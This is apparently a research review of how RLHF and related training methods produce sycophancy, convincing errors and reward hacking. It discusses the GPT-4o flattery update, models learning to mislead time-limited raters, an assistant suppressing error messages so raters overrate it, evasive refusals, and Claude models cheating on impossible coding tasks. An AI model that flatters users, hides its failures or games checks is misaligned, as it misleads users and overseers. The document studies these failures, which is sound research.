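| Dataset | Who judged | More agreeable answer won | Less agreeable answer won | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
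|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowdworkers in the role of user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares chatbots | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Recruits in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. The last column matters more for sycophancy, and there the datasets show opposite preferences. Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured answers that went along with invalid claims about morals or relationships, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured answers that didn't. The comparison can't isolate the effect of who the raters were, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions. But it is evidence against the idea that human raters reward flattery whatever they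 are asked.

### Raters who wrote the prompt themselves

Chatbot Arena's voters write their own questions, which may explain part of the difference. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might favour agreement. A rater may choose the kinder, more face-saving answer without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and prefer the answer that confirms it. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they are the most likely to hold the beliefs in them. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when the raters wrote the prompts than when they are independent.

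The differences between the datasets are broadly consistent with this explanation. In Community Alignment, some prompts had many judges, most of whom can't have written the prompt. The effect of stakes is also consistent with it. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 percentage points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones. Among Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were role-playing, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. People with a real problem may want reassurance more as the problem gets worse, but a difference between two datasets could have many other explanations.

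Raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with a mistaken user even when they did not write the prompt. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to a user who had stated a common misconception. One answer agreed persuasively, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which some of them may have shared.

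The experiments in *Science* are only weak evidence against the conjecture. The boost in quality ratings was smaller when people discussed their own conflicts (0.46 points) than when they imagined someone else's (0.64 and 0.90). But the participants with imagined conflicts were told to take the user's side of the story, so they weren't independent raters. They also read a single reply, while the others had a long conversation. Nobody seems to have asked a prompt's author and a stranger to judge the same answers and then trained a model on each set of choices.

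### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved ratings from a very large number of users, who judged responses to their own prompts. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

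OpenAI gave a brief first explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It described using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of teaching its models.

In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a new reward signal based on those thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not say who or what supplied the primary signal.

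Giving more weight to user ratings can make a model agree with users more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores agreeing answers 1 point lower than corrections, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 2 points higher. If the user ratings have 20% of the weight, agreeing answers score 0.4 points lower overall, and training at β = 5 lowers agreement from 30% to about 5%. If they have 40%, with the same raters and answers, agreeing answers score 0.2 points higher overall, and the same training raises agreement from 30% to 54%.

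OpenAI could have caught the problem before release. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its changed tone and style. But nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and none of the company's pre-deployment checks tested for it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

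The trial with users was a poor safeguard against this failure because it measured whether people liked the model, and the new reward signal had trained the model to be liked. The testers applied a different standard because they had absorbed OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

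By the definitions used here, the immediate cause was the developer's choice, because OpenAI decided to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, set their weight and overrode its testers. But the episode also fits what critics of the method argue, because the update amplified users' existing preference for agreement.

### How far different raters would help

Recruiting a different mix of people would probably not help much. Cheng and colleagues found that none of the traits they tested, such as gender, personality and use of AI, reliably changed how much people preferred the flattering replies. All the participants were Americans, though, so raters elsewhere might differ.

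Using raters who aren't involved in the situation is more promising. The online community read the same kind of disputes from the outside and condemned the user, while participants who put themselves in the user's place gave higher marks to the reply that took the user's side. The tasks differ, since the community judged conduct and the participants judged replies, but people are plausibly better at recognising bad behaviour when it isn't theirs. A developer could send users' prompts to independent raters and ask whether an answer is sound, instead of whether they like it.

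Developers can reduce some sycophancy after the raters have finished. Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers, followed by the assistant's acknowledgement, into the conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. Answers selected with this added text were consistently less sycophantic than answers selected without it. The raters and the reward model were the same in both cases, so at least part of the sycophancy came from how the developer used the model.

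If training optimizes strongly for approval, better raters also need to be better by a wide margin. In Chatbot Arena pairs where one answer was more agreeable, that answer won 59% of the time, compared with 52% in Community Alignment. If those rates reflected only a preference for agreement, training at β = 5 would raise a model's agreement rate from 30% to 72% with Chatbot Arena's raters and to 41% with Community Alignment's. Switching to the Community Alignment raters would remove most of the increase but not all of it. To prevent any increase, a developer needs raters who are neutral or prefer corrections, as Community Alignment's raters did for invalid moral claims.

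Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from written rules or AI judges, which might avoid inheriting human biases, though that depends on the rules. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy, the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

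They then trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that followed such criteria. After 1,000 steps, models trained to favour one of 20 selected qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to favour its opposite. The gap was only 0.3 points after 10 steps, so training amplified an AI judge's bias much as theory predicts for human raters. The researchers had picked qualities that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, so the result shows that AI feedback can have this problem, but not how often it does.

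Sycophancy also varies widely between finished models. When the same team gave 14 commercial and open models prompts containing doubtful claims, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Placing a short profile of the user before the prompt raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The developers don't publish enough about their training to explain the spread. But at least some of the models that scored near zero had probably learned from human feedback, which suggests that raters' preference for agreement doesn't make severe sycophancy unavoidable.

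### Penalising agreement

A developer can also leave the raters' choices alone and subtract points for agreeing with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the simple case with a 1-point gap, λ is 1 at any pressure, which cancels the gap exactly, so the model still agrees 30% of the time. If corrections already earn more reward than agreement, λ is zero and training can reduce agreement. The team proved that the resulting policy is the closest (in KL divergence) to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all policies that agree no more than the starting model does. That makes it a good way to keep the other benefits of training.

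This goal is modest, though, because it only keeps the model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before RLHF, and base models can be quite sycophantic. With a larger penalty, such as λ = 3 with β = 1, agreement would drop from 30% to about 5%.

The formula sets a separate penalty for each prompt, which would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. It keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts. They did not train a model with either version, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward model picked the best of several answers.

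The penalty should apply only where the user is wrong, and the hard part for the developer is telling which beliefs are false. If the same 1-point penalty applied to correct beliefs, a model that had agreed with 90% of them would agree with only 77% at β = 1, assuming the reward was otherwise neutral. A developer can look up the answer to a question about muscle and fat, but there may be no such answer for a quarrel between friends.

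The developer also needs a detector of agreement, and training will exploit its mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's. Users imply beliefs without stating them, and a detector can easily confuse neutrality with mild endorsement. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the chatbot replies, "You did what's right for you." The reply is flattery, but it contradicts what the user said, so a simple detector would miss it and the penalty on agreement would not apply.

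## Answers that human raters cannot judge

Raters who like flattery can often do better when a developer asks them a different question, but that doesn't help when they can't tell which answer is right. Critics of RLHF argue that because training rewards the answers raters approve, it can raise approval without raising correctness on tasks where raters approve wrong answers.

### What the argument leaves out

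Few people dispute that RLHF rewards approval or that raters sometimes approve wrong answers. Whether this makes RLHF a flawed method also depends on how easily the model can produce a right answer.

Suppose raters approve every right answer and every convincing wrong one, and reject only visibly wrong answers. Approved answers score 1 and rejected answers score 0, and the developer trains at β = 5.

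| | Right | Wrong but convincing | Visibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier question, before training | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Easier question, after training | 66% | 33% | under 1% |
| Harder question, before training | 2% | 20% | 78% |
| Harder question, after training | 9% | 89% | 2% |

After training, raters approve nearly 100% of the answers to both questions. Training helps a lot on the easier question because it eliminates the visible errors. Raters give right answers and convincing errors the same score, so the ratio between them stays at two to one. On the harder question, the model gave few right answers before training, and most of the new approval goes to convincing errors.

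In both cases, raters end up approving more than 95% of the answers that are still wrong. Researchers can't tell from that figure alone whether training has made a model worse, so they also have to measure correctness by some standard other than the raters' opinion.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness on two tasks with answer keys. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers hired 35 raters for this task through Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The answer key came from people who had worked without a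 time limit.

In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a set problem. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34. On both tasks, raters earned more money for correct judgements.

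The models learned first by imitating existing answers and then by reinforcement learning. For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and one to people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings to fit a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Raters in a pilot had also relied on a few simple tests of their own.

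| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three rows. In the middle one, raters ended up wrong more often than they would have been by chance.

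Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible raters don't explain the increase. The raters didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more plausible fabricated evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could still pass the few tests that raters wrote.

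Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less, so the problem was the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

### Was the test fair to RLHF?

The raters had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most adults around 15 minutes to read. They would presumably make fewer errors if they had time to finish the passage. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test more capable raters, but point out that companies use votes from anonymous visitors who may spend only a minute on each comparison.

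The reward set-up is a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut each story off after a few hundred tokens during training. When they checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, it judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked enough information to answer the questions. The policy therefore usually had no way to work out the right answer, and the reward models, which were given none of the story, had no way to identify it. Almost every question became an extreme version of the harder one in the first table, where being convincing is the only way to earn approval.

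Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer Llama model and prompts that had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they put the shortened stories back and kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward increased. Access to the full story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the prompts stopped the decline.

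The original researchers told them that limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators often have limited information too. That is reasonable to study, but the paper presents its set-up as standard and doesn't mention the shortened stories. A developer who gives a model a tenth of the story and then rewards it for sounding right has implemented RLHF badly.

The criticism is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become better at defending its remaining errors, as happens with the easier question in the first table. The criticism affects the programming result less, because the code cut short only about a third of the problem descriptions. But the researchers wrote the rule that set the reward for programming, and a stricter rule would have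 fixed much of the problem.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another set of tests. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers on its Marketplace benchmark received the top rating, while all four kinds of misleading language the paper tracked became more common. On questions testing political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 10% and unverified claims by about 4%.

### Work that happens out of sight

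Raters can also make mistakes because they never see what the model did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards in that case. In one example, an assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log, and the assistant can either let error messages appear in the log or suppress them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 3, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −2 because nobody knows there is something to fix. An empty log might mean that an error was hidden or that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. A rater who thinks there is only a 10% chance of a hidden error values an empty log at −0.2.

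| | True average value | Average value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left visible | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Errors suppressed | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Training rewards the assistant according to the right-hand column, so the assistant learns to suppress errors. If the rater thought a hidden error was more than 50% likely, they would rate an empty log below an error message, and the assistant would have no incentive to suppress errors.

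The general result needs only one identity. Write J for a policy's true average value and J_obs for its average value as it looks to raters. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

where Ē⁺ is the average amount by which raters overestimate what the policy does and Ē⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate it. The best policy has the highest J, while RLHF aims for the highest J_obs. If neither policy is best on both measures, the difference J_obs − J must be larger for the RLHF policy. So compared with the best policy, it makes raters overestimate more, underestimate less, or both.

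Lang and colleagues call the first of these deceptive inflation, and the second overjustification when it makes the result worse, as when an assistant fills the log with proof of success that nobody wants to read. Distrustful raters encourage overjustification, so telling raters to be suspicious isn't a general solution. The proof, which also covers direct preference optimisation, assumes unlimited comparisons and raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, given what they believe.

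A developer who knows what raters believe when they see a log can correct for those beliefs. This correction led to the best policy in three of four small simulated cases (once by luck, according to the researchers), while ordinary RLHF never found it. But the correction can't always work. The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so a developer can't learn from any number of comparisons how much people would mind the suppression.

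The developer can often show raters more information, which is how OpenAI fixed the problem with the robot hand. With long tasks, though, someone then has to read all that information.

### Long tasks in 2025 and 2026

The models in those experiments are now obsolete, and AI agents now carry out tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps. A rater who reads only an agent's final report learns little about how well it did the task. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a coding agent working in business software almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, poor or wrong.

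Checking every step is possible but takes a lot of work. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people marked each step of 2,620 runs as correct or incorrect. The runs had between 20 and 200 steps, so this took at least 52,000 judgements. Most of the mistakes that started a failure were errors of reasoning and planning, which don't produce an error message.

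People can agree closely on whether an AI agent completed a long task when they have enough information. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI judged whether agents had completed long computer tasks, using every action, every screenshot and a list of criteria. Two students gave the same verdict on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were right, but it is encouraging for RLHF on tasks where someone can write down the criteria for success in advance.

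People supervising agents in their daily work are less thorough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues took a similar shortcut.

### More time, more expertise, more help

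A defender of RLHF can reply that developers should hire experts, give them more time and provide better tools. The evidence on time is discouraging. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), raters looked for flaws in summaries with no time limit and instructions to be thorough. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that another rater had planted, and raters working alone found it 27% of the time. Summaries are not a hard case, since OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes evaluating one as a well-understood task that takes about ten minutes.

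Experienced programmers with far more time also missed many errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. The people who planted the bugs were asked to choose ones that an AI critic sometimes missed, so if anything the test favoured the humans. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they didn't know some software libraries and some bugs were very hard to find.

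Subject experts also have trouble judging other kinds of work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

AI assistance does help. When Saunders and colleagues showed raters eight AI-written critiques of each summary, the raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time instead of 27%, though they still missed more than half. The proportion of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed, so they weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested.

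McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor reviewed answers rated flawless without seeing a critique, 6% got a substantially lower rating. The gap exaggerates the benefit of seeing a critique, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. But even at 6%, a reward model would learn from many bad answers labelled as flawless. The researchers assumed that catching more errors would lead to a better chatbot. They didn't test this because a full comparison would have been too expensive, and they warned that critics could also introduce consistent biases.

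Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, has produced moderate gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI lowered accuracy by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. It also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

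More elaborate help isn't always better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people with structured assistance did no better overall than people who consulted the model they were checking. Experts considered much of the AI-written guidance in the second study unhelpful. By contrast, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), AI assistance maintained or improved the detection rate on six of seven legal requirements for people reviewing court papers. The researchers suggest looking for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. An assistant saves a reviewer hours by pointing to the relevant page, but it can't do much if the reviewer wouldn't understand that page.

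Two findings suggest that the gains may shrink as models improve. Saunders and colleagues found that models could often tell that an answer was flawed without being able to explain the flaw, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight methods, all of which succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

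### Where experts disagree

Some questions have no answer key, and the best available standard is what experts think. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score model-written research proposals. Four researchers independently scored each set of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared the two pairs' preferences.

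| Judgements compared | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |
| Final set of 92 comparisons, also requiring a clear gap in scores | 77% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more often than they would by chance. If every comparison had a right answer and they erred independently, that rate would mean each was right about 62% of the time. Discussion helped partly because some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, a problem a developer can fix. Others reflected different views about whether a technique would work.

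The 77% is the best case, since it comes from comparisons that Baig and colleagues had selected for confidence and a wide gap in scores. A stricter calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 comparisons. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. A company that hired these researchers as raters would get much better labels than from the public, but its reward model would still be trained on a good deal of disagreement.

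Experts in other fields also agree more about results than about reasons or importance. In *IMProofBench* (2025), graders of AI-written answers to research-level mathematics problems agreed 94% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 67% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. They gave the same overall progress grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, 56% of the time. Scientists assessing peer-review comments for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) agreed 86% of the time on whether a comment was correct, but chance alone would have produced about 80% because they accepted most comments. They agreed 60% of the time on how significant a comment was.

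### What other methods share with RLHF

Much of this problem would remain if developers gave up RLHF, because the alternatives are also limited by what people can judge. Developers could train a model to imitate expert answers, but writing a correct answer is usually harder than checking one, and an expert who overlooks a flaw in someone else's proof may well make the same mistake in their own. They could have an AI judge apply written rules, but someone would have to check that it applied them correctly. Outside auditors would have to read the same long logs and plausible arguments.

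Automated audits don't yet solve the problem. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but on programs from the RLHF model it did little better than guessing. Automatic checks can replace human judgement where someone can specify success completely, which the two simple tests in the same experiment did not do.

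Waiting to judge an answer can also help, because people can recognize some bad advice once they act on it. *RLHS* (2025) trains models on feedback that takes simulated outcomes into account. In its human study, ordinary RLHF scored marginally higher on immediate satisfaction, but the models trained with hindsight did better on every measure when the researchers tested them outside their training setting. Developers can use this approach without changing who the raters are, if the outcomes of their tasks show up soon enough.

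RLHF adds a search for high scores to what a model learns by imitation. A model that imitates people picks up errors at roughly the rate people make them, but RLHF reinforces an error that raters can't see as much as a right answer. Wen and colleagues started with models that had learned by imitation, and raters approved 30% to 47% of those models' wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, the same pool of raters approved 48% to 70%. Fuller stories or stricter tests would probably have reduced the increase. But as long as raters miss some errors, optimising for their approval will tend to favour those errors over the ones they catch, which is a limit of the method.

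Direct preference optimisation also tends to produce convincing errors, as would training a model to win debates before a human judge. This tendency doesn't by itself justify going back to imitation. On the easier question in the first table, giving up RLHF to avoid convincing errors would also mean losing the rise in right answers from 40% to 66%.

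## Experiments that separate the explanations

If flattery, padding and convincing errors came only from human raters, they would disappear when something else did the judging. Since 2022, developers have been replacing human judgements with those of an AI model, a checklist or a program, partly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. They keep the reinforcement learning and can leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged, so the replacement is a rough test of which problems the raters caused.

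### Written principles instead of raters

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human comparisons for teaching the model to be helpful, but used an AI model instead of human raters to judge which answers were harmful. The researchers started with a model that would help with almost anything and gave it harmful requests, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They had it criticise and rewrite its answers according to a written principle, then trained it to imitate the rewritten versions. The resulting model wrote pairs of answers to further harmful requests, and a separate model picked the less harmful answer in each pair, using one of 16 principles drawn at random. The researchers combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted a reward model to them, and ran reinforcement learning with the same settings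 as in their earlier work.

The most obvious change was that the new model almost never gave a stock refusal to sensitive questions. Anthropic's earlier model, trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness, had often done so. Crowdworkers also judged the new model less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

Anthropic had told the human raters to choose the more harmless answer, and a refusal to engage is completely harmless, so the evasiveness probably resulted from Anthropic's choice of instructions. The crowdworkers who later compared the finished models were instead told to prefer an answer that explained its objection to an equally harmless one that dodged the question. They also came from a different vendor, and the two models had started reinforcement learning from different points. The experiment therefore can't show that an AI judge does better than people with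 the same instructions.

Overoptimisation survived the change of judge. Models that trained for too long became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. Since no person had compared answers for harmlessness, raters with a taste for reassurance don't explain this on their own. (The human comparisons about helpfulness may have contributed, and the AI judge could have picked up the same taste from human writing.)

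When the AI judge reasoned before choosing, it usually gave its choice a probability of nearly 100%, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 99% implies a gap of about 4.6 between the two answers' scores, while a label of 60% implies a gap of 0.41. Capping the labels therefore works much like reducing the optimisation pressure, and a developer can do it with any judge.

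### Only the labels changed

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a cleaner comparison. They trained some reward models on existing human labels and others on labels from a large version of PaLM 2, then used each reward model to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. People who had not supplied the training labels judged the results.

| Task | What people judged | Human labels | AI labels |
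|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation | Preferred to the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | Answers rated harmless (64% at the start) | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness is large. When people compared the two kinds of summary directly, each won half the time. Both kinds of training made answers longer, so a model can learn to write at length without human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They also found that combining the two worked no better than using human labels alone.

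Equal popularity doesn't mean that the two sets of labels contained the same errors, because the evaluators were people and the test can't reveal an error that most people would miss. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports opposite results on two measures. After basic AI feedback, a model won more of its comparisons with the original, but people found fewer of its answers satisfactory. The AI judge had been poor at recognising correct answers on some kinds of task, and the reward model was trained on its mistaken labels.

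AI judges aren't reliably more accurate than people. Yan and colleagues report that their human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators about 64%. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which people and AI judges disagreed in up to 10%, 22% or 46% of cases, depending on the task.

AI judges also have biases. Lee and colleagues found that the order of two answers affected which one the judge chose, especially with smaller judges, so they ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. Other biases are harder to average away when one AI model supplies every label, because its blind spots stay the same throughout, while a hundred raters with different blind spots partly correct each other. Bai and colleagues varied the question by drawing from 16 principles, but the same model still judged the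 answers.

### Checklists

Developers can also break quality down into a checklist, or rubric. For the flat sourdough loaf, the rubric might give three points for identifying a weak starter, two for explaining how to feed it and one for suggesting a suitable temperature. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns.

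*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used such rewards to train a small open model on medical and scientific questions. It compared training with a weak judge to training with a strong one, keeping every other setting the same. Three leading models then applied the same checklists to the answers, and the researchers counted how often all three rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly credited.

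| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| New credit that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Fall in overall quality on a 7-point scale, medicine | 2.26 | 0.95 |
| Fall in overall quality on a 7-point scale, science | 1.65 | 0.31 |

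The better judge made a large difference, much as a critic of careless raters would expect. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. For example, both sometimes gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

But quality fell even with the strong judge, and Mahmoud and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the checklists. In the medical run, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the checklist, and the original model's answers on 78% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore gain a lot by adding material, even if some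 of it was wrong.

All the judges in this experiment were AI models, and each set-up had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the pattern fits other work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and wordiness among the tricks models use when an AI grades them against a checklist.

Flattery and padding can therefore appear when nobody pays people to compare answers, so ordinary raters can't be the only cause. Raters may still contribute to these failures in RLHF, because the same failure can have different causes. People may choose a longer answer because it looks thorough, while a checklist gives it points for each extra item. As Casper and colleagues point out, AI feedback also depends on people, who wrote the text the judge learned from and control its instructions. An AI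 judge that rewards flattery may have acquired that preference from human raters in its own training.

### Rewards checked by a program

Programs that check mathematical answers or code are a better test because flattery does not affect their scores. Models trained this way still learn to exploit loopholes in the checks.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of Anthropic's model cards, gives results for coding problems that were impossible to solve as intended. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of them and Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5%. With a prompt that discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 20% for Mythos Preview. Newer models have replaced both.

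Cheating during training can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model trained on 80 sets of tasks with known loopholes learned to cheat, and then took seriously harmful actions in simulations to get a high score. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models became more misaligned only in training runs where they learned to cheat. The misalignment spread much less when the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, so the damage also depended on the developer's instructions.

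Most tasks have no perfect check, so these results don't show how far a faulty check moved training from the true goal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that has a perfect check. The model had to name the features of a request that determined whether a security policy allowed or blocked it. A program could work through all 124,416 possible requests and calculate exactly which features mattered. The researchers trained the model against several faulty checks while scoring every answer with the perfect one.

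One faulty checker tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. An answer that names every feature always passes this test, and the model moved towards naming them all. In one example from late in training, it named eight features where three would have been enough. The average score from the faulty checker reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training against the exact checker raised the true score to 0.87. In ten repetitions with other models and settings, the faulty checker always produced a worse model than the exact one, and in seven the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

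Not every fault led to padding. A checker that tested only whether the model stated the right decision gave full marks almost from the start, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. An AI judge did no harm because it still ranked the answers in roughly the right order. In the main runs, at the same rate of misranked answers, checkers that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

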